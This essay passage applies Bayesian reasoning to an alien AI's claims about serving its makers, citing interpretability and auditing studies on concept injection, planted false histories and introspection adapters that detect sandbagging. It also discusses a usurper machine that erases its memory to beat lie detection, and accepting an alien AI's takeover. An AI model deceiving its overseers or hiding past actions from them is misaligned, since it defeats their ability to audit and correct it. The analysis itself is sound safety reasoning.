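People judging an alien machine would have almost none of this evidence. They would have no earlier models from the same makers, no knowledge of how it was trained, and no deliberately misaligned versions for comparison. They could watch how it behaved, but a patient machine could behave well for much longer than a few weeks. They also could not rely on METR's main reason for reassurance, because they could not assume that a machine that had crossed interstellar space, or persuaded people to run it, had limited capabilities.

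### A machine that sincerely misremembers

Most of these methods aim to get a machine to reveal what it is hiding, so they would not help if its memory was wrong and it was hiding nothing.

In a small example of this, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's answers, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model said the word had been an accident. In another version, Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from just before the word appeared. This time, the model said it had meant to say "bread", even though Lindsey had inserted the word.

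The model appears to check its earlier internal state to decide whether it intended a word. This method is sensible, and it gave the right answer until someone changed that state. An alien machine might similarly consult its records to establish that it had always served its makers. If someone had forged those records, both we and the machine would be deceived. An introspection adapter would probably draw out the same false history, since the machine would have stored it.

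AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that we could expose a false history by comparing it with the machine's conduct. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations of PRISM-4, a fictional AI system made by a fictional company, Nexus Research. When the researchers told the models that they were PRISM-4, the models behaved as the documents described, though they may only have been playing a part. Still, a machine trained on an invented record of loyal service might become loyal in its everyday behaviour, and its conduct would then seem to confirm the record.

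Over long periods, a record could also change without anyone meaning to deceive. Suppose a machine copies its memory once every thousand years, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing what the record says about the makers' fate. After a million years and a thousand copies, the chance that the record is still correct is about 37 per cent. The machine could protect against random damage by keeping several copies and comparing them, but this would not help if someone, possibly the machine itself, changed all of them.

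The machine might edit its memory simply to save space. It could first shorten a detailed account of a coup to "we removed the makers' council and took over its duties". Thousands of years later, it might shorten that to "we took over the council's duties", and later still to "we carry out the council's duties". Each version would be a fair summary of the one before, and a machine that had only the last one could sincerely say "I serve my makers".

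A usurper might also erase the truth deliberately. If it expected to meet strangers who were good at detecting lies, the safest way to deceive them would be to forget what it had done, because then even skilful questioning couldn't reveal it. But it would also lose information it might need later, such as which of its makers had escaped, so not every usurper would think the deception worthwhile.

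### Experimenting on an alien program

If the alien speaker were a program running on our own computers, we could try some of these methods on it. For example, we could start its sentences for it, or compare its memory when it was discussing its makers with its memory when it was discussing the weather, to find a pattern we could plant in its memory. We could do none of this with a text-only broadcast, and we could do it with a probe only if the probe first gave us access to its workings.

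But the alien program might not have anything like layers or activations, and we could easily damage it. When Lindsey planted concepts too strongly, Opus 4.1 lost track of its identity or produced garbled text. With "vegetables" planted, it said fruits and vegetables were good for it. Opus 4.1's developers could see that something was wrong because they knew how it normally spoke, but we might mistake an alien program's garbled answer for a meaningful one.

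Introspection adapters would be harder to apply, because they depend on a comparison. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the relationship as:

**parameters of the fine-tuned model = parameters of the base model + change made by fine-tuning**

The adapter learns to describe a change from the base model, but we would have no earlier version of the alien program, so anything we wanted to know about would already be in its base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this more difficult case with two behaviours. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, it reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers. When the behaviours were in the base model from the start, the figures fell to 8 and 10 per cent. Without the adapter, the models never reported either behaviour.

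Those results are encouraging because the adapter revealed something that direct questioning had not. But Shenoy and colleagues knew which reports were true. In the sandbagging test, 15.8 per cent of the adapter's answers contained false reports, so a true report that appeared in only 8 or 10 per cent would be hard to pick out without that knowledge.

We could measure how accurately the alien program describes itself by training copies of it to have habits we chose, then counting how often they described those habits correctly. This would be far better than having no measure at all. But a program that correctly described a habit it learned in a laboratory last month might still be wrong about what happened to its makers a million years ago.

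## Calculating how far the claims should move our estimates

Nobody has measured how often alien machines tell the truth, so we can't calculate exactly how far one's claims should move our estimates. But we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the effect under any rates we assume, and to see which assumptions matter most. All the probabilities given here for the machine are illustrations.

Investigators can estimate the reliability of human witnesses better than that of alien machines, because we have no sample of alien machines to test. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (2016) discusses a witness who reports the colour of a taxi. An adviser says the witness would give this report 90 per cent of the time if it was true and 10 per cent if it was false, a likelihood ratio of 9. The adviser could get such figures by testing people unconnected with the case, or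 by examining the witness in a laboratory.

### The origin and values claims

Suppose we start with even odds that the machine is faithful or a usurper. A faithful machine would say "My makers are alive and I serve them" 90 per cent of the time, and a usurper would say it 75 per cent of the time. Then:

**1 × (0.90 ÷ 0.75) = 1.2**

Odds of 1.2 to 1 are a probability of about 55 per cent, so the claim has raised our belief by only five percentage points, from 50 per cent. Our starting point affects the result much more than the claim does. Someone who began at 10 per cent would rise to 12, and someone who began at 90 would rise to 92.

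We would learn more if we asked the machine about its makers and it did not make the claim. A faithful machine would omit the claim 10 per cent of the time and a usurper 25 per cent, so our belief that the machine was faithful would fall from 50 to 29 per cent. The question is therefore worth asking, even though we would learn little from the answer we expect.

It would be convenient to have a method that didn't require us to make up these percentages. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, propose one for sources about which we know only that they are better than chance and less than perfect. They average the result over all such degrees of reliability. For one claim with a starting probability of *a*, this works out as:

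**average belief after the report = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) × ln(1 ÷ *a*)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. An even chance rises to 69 per cent, much higher than 55. But the method assumes that the speaker is more likely to make the claim if it is true, and it gives nearly perfect sources as much weight as nearly useless ones. These assumptions may be fair for a bystander who saw a taxi, but a usurper has a motive to say its makers are alive, so the claim could be nearly useless as evidence. If usurpers made it more often than faithful machines did, hearing it should lower our estimate that it is true.

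The values claim, "I wish you no harm," is even weaker evidence. If a harmless machine would say it 95 per cent of the time and a hostile one 90 per cent, hearing it raises an even chance that the machine is harmless to about 51 per cent. Suppose the machine then shows us how to disable it, which a harmless machine would do 30 per cent of the time and a hostile one 3 per cent. Because a harmless machine is ten times as likely to do this, our estimate would rise to about 91 per cent.

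### When the machine admits something damaging

Suppose the machine says instead that it replaced its makers. A usurper might admit this 5 per cent of the time, while a faithful machine might falsely say it 0.1 per cent of the time. The admission is then 50 times as likely to come from a usurper, which raises the probability that we are dealing with one from 50 to 98 per cent. It is strong evidence even though most usurpers would never make it, because faithful machines would make it far less often.

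Courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A dead man's remark that he owed his neighbour $10,000 could qualify. In a criminal case, if the statement exposed the speaker to prosecution, the court also requires corroborating circumstances.

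Judges can apply this rule because they know that people dislike debt and prison, and they know some of the exceptions, such as a father who confesses to protect his son. We would not know what an alien machine wanted to avoid. A faithful machine might falsely confess to overthrowing its makers to frighten us away from building AI, perhaps for our own good. If a faithful machine would do so 4 per cent of the time, the ratio falls from 50 to 1.25, and our belief that the machine we are hearing from is a usurper rises only to 56 per cent. At 1 per cent, the ratio is 5 and the belief is 83 per cent.

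The usurper behaves the same way in all three cases. The results differ only because faithful machines confess falsely at different rates, and how often they do so may range from never to fairly often. An apparent admission might also be a boast if the machine came from a society that admired machines for outgrowing their makers.

### The filter claim

Now suppose the machine adds a figure to its filter claim and says that 90 per cent of the civilizations it watched were destroyed by machines they built. Our own estimate before hearing this was 30 per cent. If we think there is a 10 per cent chance that the report tracks the truth, and that otherwise it tells us nothing, our new estimate is:

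**(0.10 × 90%) + (0.90 × 30%) = 36%**

If we later caught the machine inventing civilizations, we would go back to 30 per cent, but no lower, because a speaker that ignores the truth is not reliably wrong. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) treats evidence in court this way, separating the truth of a claim from the credibility of its source, so that a discredited witness has little or no effect on what the court believes.

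But this calculation leaves our trust in the machine at 10 per cent whatever it says, even though a surprising statement should affect how much we trust the speaker. Bovens and Hartmann contrast truth-tellers, who are always right, with randomizers, who flip a coin to affirm or deny a claim. Their model fixes a source's reliability in advance, but we can extend it to a speaker that might be either.

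Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine tells the truth, and that otherwise it picks one of the ten round figures from 10 to 100 per cent at random. Before it spoke, we thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the true figure was about 90. A truthful machine would therefore have had a 2 per cent chance of saying "90", and a machine answering at random a 10 per cent chance. Hearing "90" cuts the odds that the machine is truthful by a factor of five. The probability that it is truthful falls from 10 to about 2 per cent, and our estimate of the danger rises only to 31 per cent.

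The result depends on how often a speaker that ignored the truth would choose this figure:

| Chance that such a speaker would say "90" | Our trust in the report afterwards | Our new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 30.3% |
| 10% | 2% | 31% |
| 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 18% | 41% |

So 36 per cent is correct only if a speaker that ignored the truth would say "90" exactly as often as we expected 90 to be true. A machine that wanted to alarm us would say "90" much more often, so the top row would apply. The bottom row would apply if we knew that such machines had a strong reason to play down the danger.

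Hume proposed a similar test for miracles. He wrote that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. We can make the same comparison for the filter claim. The report is more likely than not to track the truth only if a speaker that ignored the truth would say "90" less than once in 450 times. We could hardly be that confident about a stranger whose aims we don't know.

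Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, objected that we believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result even though that result was extremely improbable beforehand. We are right to believe it for the reason Bolzano gave, that a newspaper that made a mistake would be very unlikely to print those particular numbers. The filter claim doesn't have this advantage, because a high figure is an obvious choice for anyone who wants to frighten us.

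Past false reports should also lower our estimate. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) treats both the frequency of an event and the error rate of witnesses as unknown, but assumes that at most 20 per cent of reports are wrong. Under its formula, a first report is 90 per cent likely to be true. That probability falls to 76 per cent after one false report, 45 per cent after five and 29 per cent after ten, because each false report suggests that the event is rarer and the witnesses less reliable than we thought.

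### Which civilizations did the machine count?

Even an honest figure of 90 per cent depends on which civilizations are counted. Suppose that out of 1,000 civilizations, 700 died of war, disease or other causes before they could build thinking machines, and that machines destroyed 270 of the other 300. The alien machine could truthfully say that machines destroyed 90 per cent of the civilizations that built them, or 27 per cent of all civilizations. The second figure is slightly below our own estimate. The first would matter more to us, because we are already building such machines.

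The machine might also have noticed some civilizations more easily than others. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations built thinking machines and that 300 of them were destroyed by those machines. If the destroying machines then spread between the stars, a watcher might notice 270 of the 300 disasters but only 30 of the 700 survivors. It would sincerely report that 90 per cent of the civilizations had been destroyed, when the true figure was 30 per cent. A watcher could instead underestimate the share destroyed if the destroying machines hid and the survivors sent out radio signals.

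A speaker that wanted to mislead us could produce the same result by choosing its examples. If it had watched 10,000 civilizations, it could describe 100 real ones and make the danger look as high or low as it liked. Checking each case would not reveal this. We would do better to choose the sample ourselves, for example by asking about every civilization it knew of within a certain distance of Earth, and then look for physical traces of the ones it listed.

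Even if a figure of 90 per cent was accurate, it would also fail to explain why the sky seems silent. If 1,000 civilizations had built thinking machines, 100 would have survived, and we might expect to see some of them. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a future catastrophe can explain the silence only if it is nearly inevitable, and that it is hard to imagine one that no civilization would escape. They suggest that the cause might have to be more general, such as technology that lets ever smaller groups cause ever greater destruction. We could therefore accept the machine's figure as a measure of how dangerous AI is without concluding that AI is the Great Filter.

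People would also start from different estimates. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Katja Grace's argument that the filter probably lies ahead of us. The argument relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that our own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. If the filter lies ahead, more civilizations reach our stage, so there are more observers like us. Before hearing from the machine, anyone who accepted this argument would expect a future catastrophe, though not necessarily one caused by machines.

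### Several speakers, or one speaker several times

Evidence from several independent witnesses can build up quickly. Bovens and Hartmann call witnesses independent if each report depends only on the fact it describes, not on what the other witnesses say. We can then multiply the likelihood ratios. Suppose three machines from unrelated civilizations make a claim we thought 10 per cent likely, and each machine's report has a ratio of 4. Together the reports have a ratio of 64, which raises the probability to 88 per cent. If the machines were copies of one another and would always say the same thing, their combined ratio would still be 4 and the probability only 31 per cent.

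Agreement between independent witnesses also gives us more confidence in each of them. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) gives an example in which witnesses report the colours of balls drawn from a box of unknown contents. When a second witness agrees with the first, the probability that the first told the truth rises from 85 to 95 per cent. When a third reports a different colour, our trust in the first two drops to 83 per cent, and our trust in the third is 76 per cent.

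Two reports are more convincing the more closely they agree. Bovens and Hartmann imagine looking for a body in Tokyo, with the map divided into 100 equally likely squares. In one case, one witness says the body is in squares 41 to 60 and another says 51 to 70, so their reports overlap in ten squares. In a second case, the witnesses say 50 to 60 and 51 to 61, which overlap in the same ten squares but agree much more closely. If each witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability that both are right is 52 per cent in the first case and 62.5 per cent in the second. Two independent machines that gave similar narrow ranges for the share of civilizations destroyed would be more convincing than two whose wide ranges happened to overlap.

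A single source can also report several separate observations. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), which deals with language models that receive earlier reports back as new input, distinguishes these from copies of the same observation. In its model, we begin by treating every level of reliability as equally likely. If a source then answers eight yes-or-no questions correctly, we should expect it to be right nine times out of ten. Two further reports could then support the same conclusion in three ways:

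- The second report is a copy of the first. The ratio for the two together is 9, the same as for one.
- The second report describes a separate observation by the same source. The ratio is 45.
- The second report comes from a different source with an equally good record. The ratio is 81.

The middle figure is below 81 because both reports are weaker if the source is less reliable than it seemed. Even 45 is too high for an alien machine, which might honestly answer the questions we can check and lie about the others.

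A usurper could exploit anyone who counted its related claims as separate evidence. The origin claim had a ratio of 1.2. If the machine made ten similar statements about its loyal service and we treated them as independent, we would multiply the ten ratios together to get 6.2 and conclude that the machine was 86 per cent likely to be faithful. But a usurper that told one of these lies would probably tell all ten. If faithful machines were just as consistent, the ten statements together would still have a ratio of 1.2.

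Testimony also becomes weaker evidence as it passes from one speaker to the next. In an 1837 book, available in English as *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"* (2019), Siméon Denis Poisson showed that many direct witnesses can make an event almost certain if each is more likely to be honest than not. A chain of witnesses, each repeating what the last one said, is much less useful. Suppose ten speakers answer a yes-or-no question, and each reports correctly 90 per cent of the time. If all ten saw the event independently and agree, their combined ratio is about 3.5 billion. If only the first saw it and the story passed through the other nine, the ratio is about 1.24. If the alien machine had learned about most lost civilizations from other machines, its history might be this kind of chain.

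We must also avoid counting the machine's arrival as evidence twice. Suppose we think usurpers are three times as likely as faithful machines to send probes to other stars. If we began with even odds that a machine was faithful, a probe's arrival would lower them to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. The origin claim would then raise this to 29 per cent. Surviving such a long journey may also be evidence that a machine is stable and loyal, but that evidence belongs in the first step, when we decide what sort of machine is likely to reach us, and gives us no reason to credit the claim more. When we judge the claim, we already know the machine is here, so we should ask only which type would be more likely to make that claim.

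### Accepting help from the speaker

A small probability can still justify a decision if enough is at stake. Turchin considers a civilization with only a 1 per cent chance of survival that receives an alien AI program. If the program is equally likely to save or destroy the civilization, running it makes survival 50 times as likely. Turchin suggests that this might be our best hope if we had no confidence that we could build safe AI and saw a catastrophe approaching.

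The arithmetic is right, and if survival is all that matters, the rule is simple:

**run the program if its chance of saving us is greater than our chance of surviving without it**

But the 50 per cent is the probability that the sender is telling the truth about the program, which is what we were trying to find out. We can't assume it is 50 per cent just because we don't know it. If Turchin's own argument about self-spreading messages were right, the chance that a message was benign could be as low as 0.1 per cent. Running the program would then cut our chance of survival from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

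We would also need to ask where the 1 per cent came from. If we believed we were doomed because the machine had told us so, it would be our source for both the danger and the remedy. Using our own estimate of 30 per cent for the danger from machines, and ignoring other dangers, we would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving without help. The filter claim would lower that to 64 per cent at worst, using the simpler calculation. In either case, running a program with an even chance of killing us would be worse than going without it.

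One commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us* is more optimistic, arguing that because AI already threatens us, it may be worth reading a message with a 10 per cent chance of being unfriendly. The commenter also suggests why friendly messages might be common. If we committed to sending only friendly ones, we could infer that many civilizations in our position had done the same. This is a somewhat better basis for an estimate than an assumed number, but it works only if other civilizations reason as we do and keep their commitments. The commenter is unsure whether the commitment would be good for us.

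Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has a different argument for accepting help. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* restates it using the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If we expected to build something like that, listening for an alien AI would be a plausible last resort. The alien AI might have escaped its makers' control too, in which case we would be no better off. But if it pursued its makers' values, Christiano thinks we should be content for it to take over the Earth, even though those values would not be ours.

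He reasons that we could just as easily have been the aliens. Suppose two civilizations each have an even chance of building a faithful machine, and neither knows yet whether it will succeed. Each values a future run by its own machine at 1, a future run by the other's faithful machine at one-half, and anything else at zero. If they refuse each other's help, each can expect 0.5. If a civilization that fails accepts the other's faithful machine, each can expect 0.5 plus a quarter of one-half, or 0.625, so both would agree to this arrangement in advance.

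For this argument, whether the machine serves its makers matters more than whether it wishes us well. This makes the origin claim more important and the values claim less so, but the machine's word raised our belief in the origin claim only from 50 to 55 per cent. We would also want to know whether the makers would have done the same for us, because we have less reason to cooperate with a civilization that would not.

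Christiano has considered a related thought experiment in which humans let a civilization evolve inside a computer simulation and hand over control to it if that seems better than risking extinction. Humans could first test whether the simulated beings would make the same offer to others. A critic replied that we understand alien evolution and societies too poorly to make such predictions accurately. With a real message from an alien machine, we would be worse off because we could not rerun its makers' history.

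The computer engineer Wei Dai is sceptical of Christiano's argument. The argument may count the same intuition twice. We might value the aliens' happiness for its own sake, and also help them because we expect civilizations that reason like us to help others. If both reasons come from a single feeling that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, adding them together would make us too generous. Christiano agrees that if one of them explained the feeling, the feeling would be weaker evidence for the other.

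We also don't know how much a future under somebody else's values is worth. Christiano once guessed that if we built an AI that didn't share our aims, what it achieved for itself might make up for about 25 per cent of the value we lost. He added that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. Some outcomes, such as a future full of suffering, might be worse than extinction, so even a civilization that was certainly doomed could reasonably refuse to run the program. We would also have to consider the danger to other worlds, since a self-spreading program could use the Earth to reach them.

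A sender capable of rescuing us might also be very good at persuading us. In *Weird question*, Christiano offered a prize for working out whether a civilization halfway across the observable universe could get our attention. He was willing to assume that it had simulated "a billion billion" civilizations like ours and knew exactly what we were looking for. If so, it would also know which offers we accept. A hostile sender could then say whatever a friendly one would, and the likelihood ratio of its message would be close to 1.

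### Heeding a warning

Heeding a warning may require much less of us than accepting an offer of help. Turchin gives the example of a warning about a dangerous experiment. We could postpone the experiment for a few years while physicists looked for the danger. We would do that even if we thought the warning was very probably false, because the delay would do little harm and we could reverse it.

If we always multiplied the chance that a warning was true by the size of the disaster, however, a speaker could make us do anything by describing a large enough disaster. We must also consider the chance that obeying would harm us. The more valuable the technology we would give up, the stronger a rival's motive to give a false warning.

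The filter claim could be a reason for precautions that require very different sacrifices. Suppose we think our machines have a 30 per cent chance of destroying us, and a programme of safety research would reduce that danger by a tenth but use up 1 per cent of the value of a good future. The research would save 3 per cent of that value, or 3.6 per cent if the machine's claim raised our estimate of the danger to 36 per cent. We should do the research in either case, so we don't need to decide whether to believe the machine.

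A permanent ban on advanced AI might remove the danger completely but take away 35 per cent of our future's value, because we would give up the cures and discoveries that AI could have brought. The ban is not worth it at our original estimate of 30 per cent, but it is just worth it at 36 per cent. We would be making that sacrifice because of six percentage points that came entirely from the machine's word. If we let the surprising figure reduce our trust in the machine, as in the calculation that gave 31 per cent, the ban would again not be worth it.

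Between these extremes, we could pause the most dangerous work for a fixed period and use the time to look for evidence that didn't come from the machine. A pause would disrupt our work more than research would but less than a ban, and we could end it if we found nothing. If the machine objected to our checking its warning before acting, we would have to consider whether it had a good reason, such as a danger too close to allow delay.

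*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* suggests that humans should warn other civilizations to be careful about listening to signals from space. Anyone who received the warning would have no better grounds for trusting us than we would have for trusting the alien machine. But they could easily follow the advice by refusing to run programs from strangers, which would be sensible whether or not we were honest.
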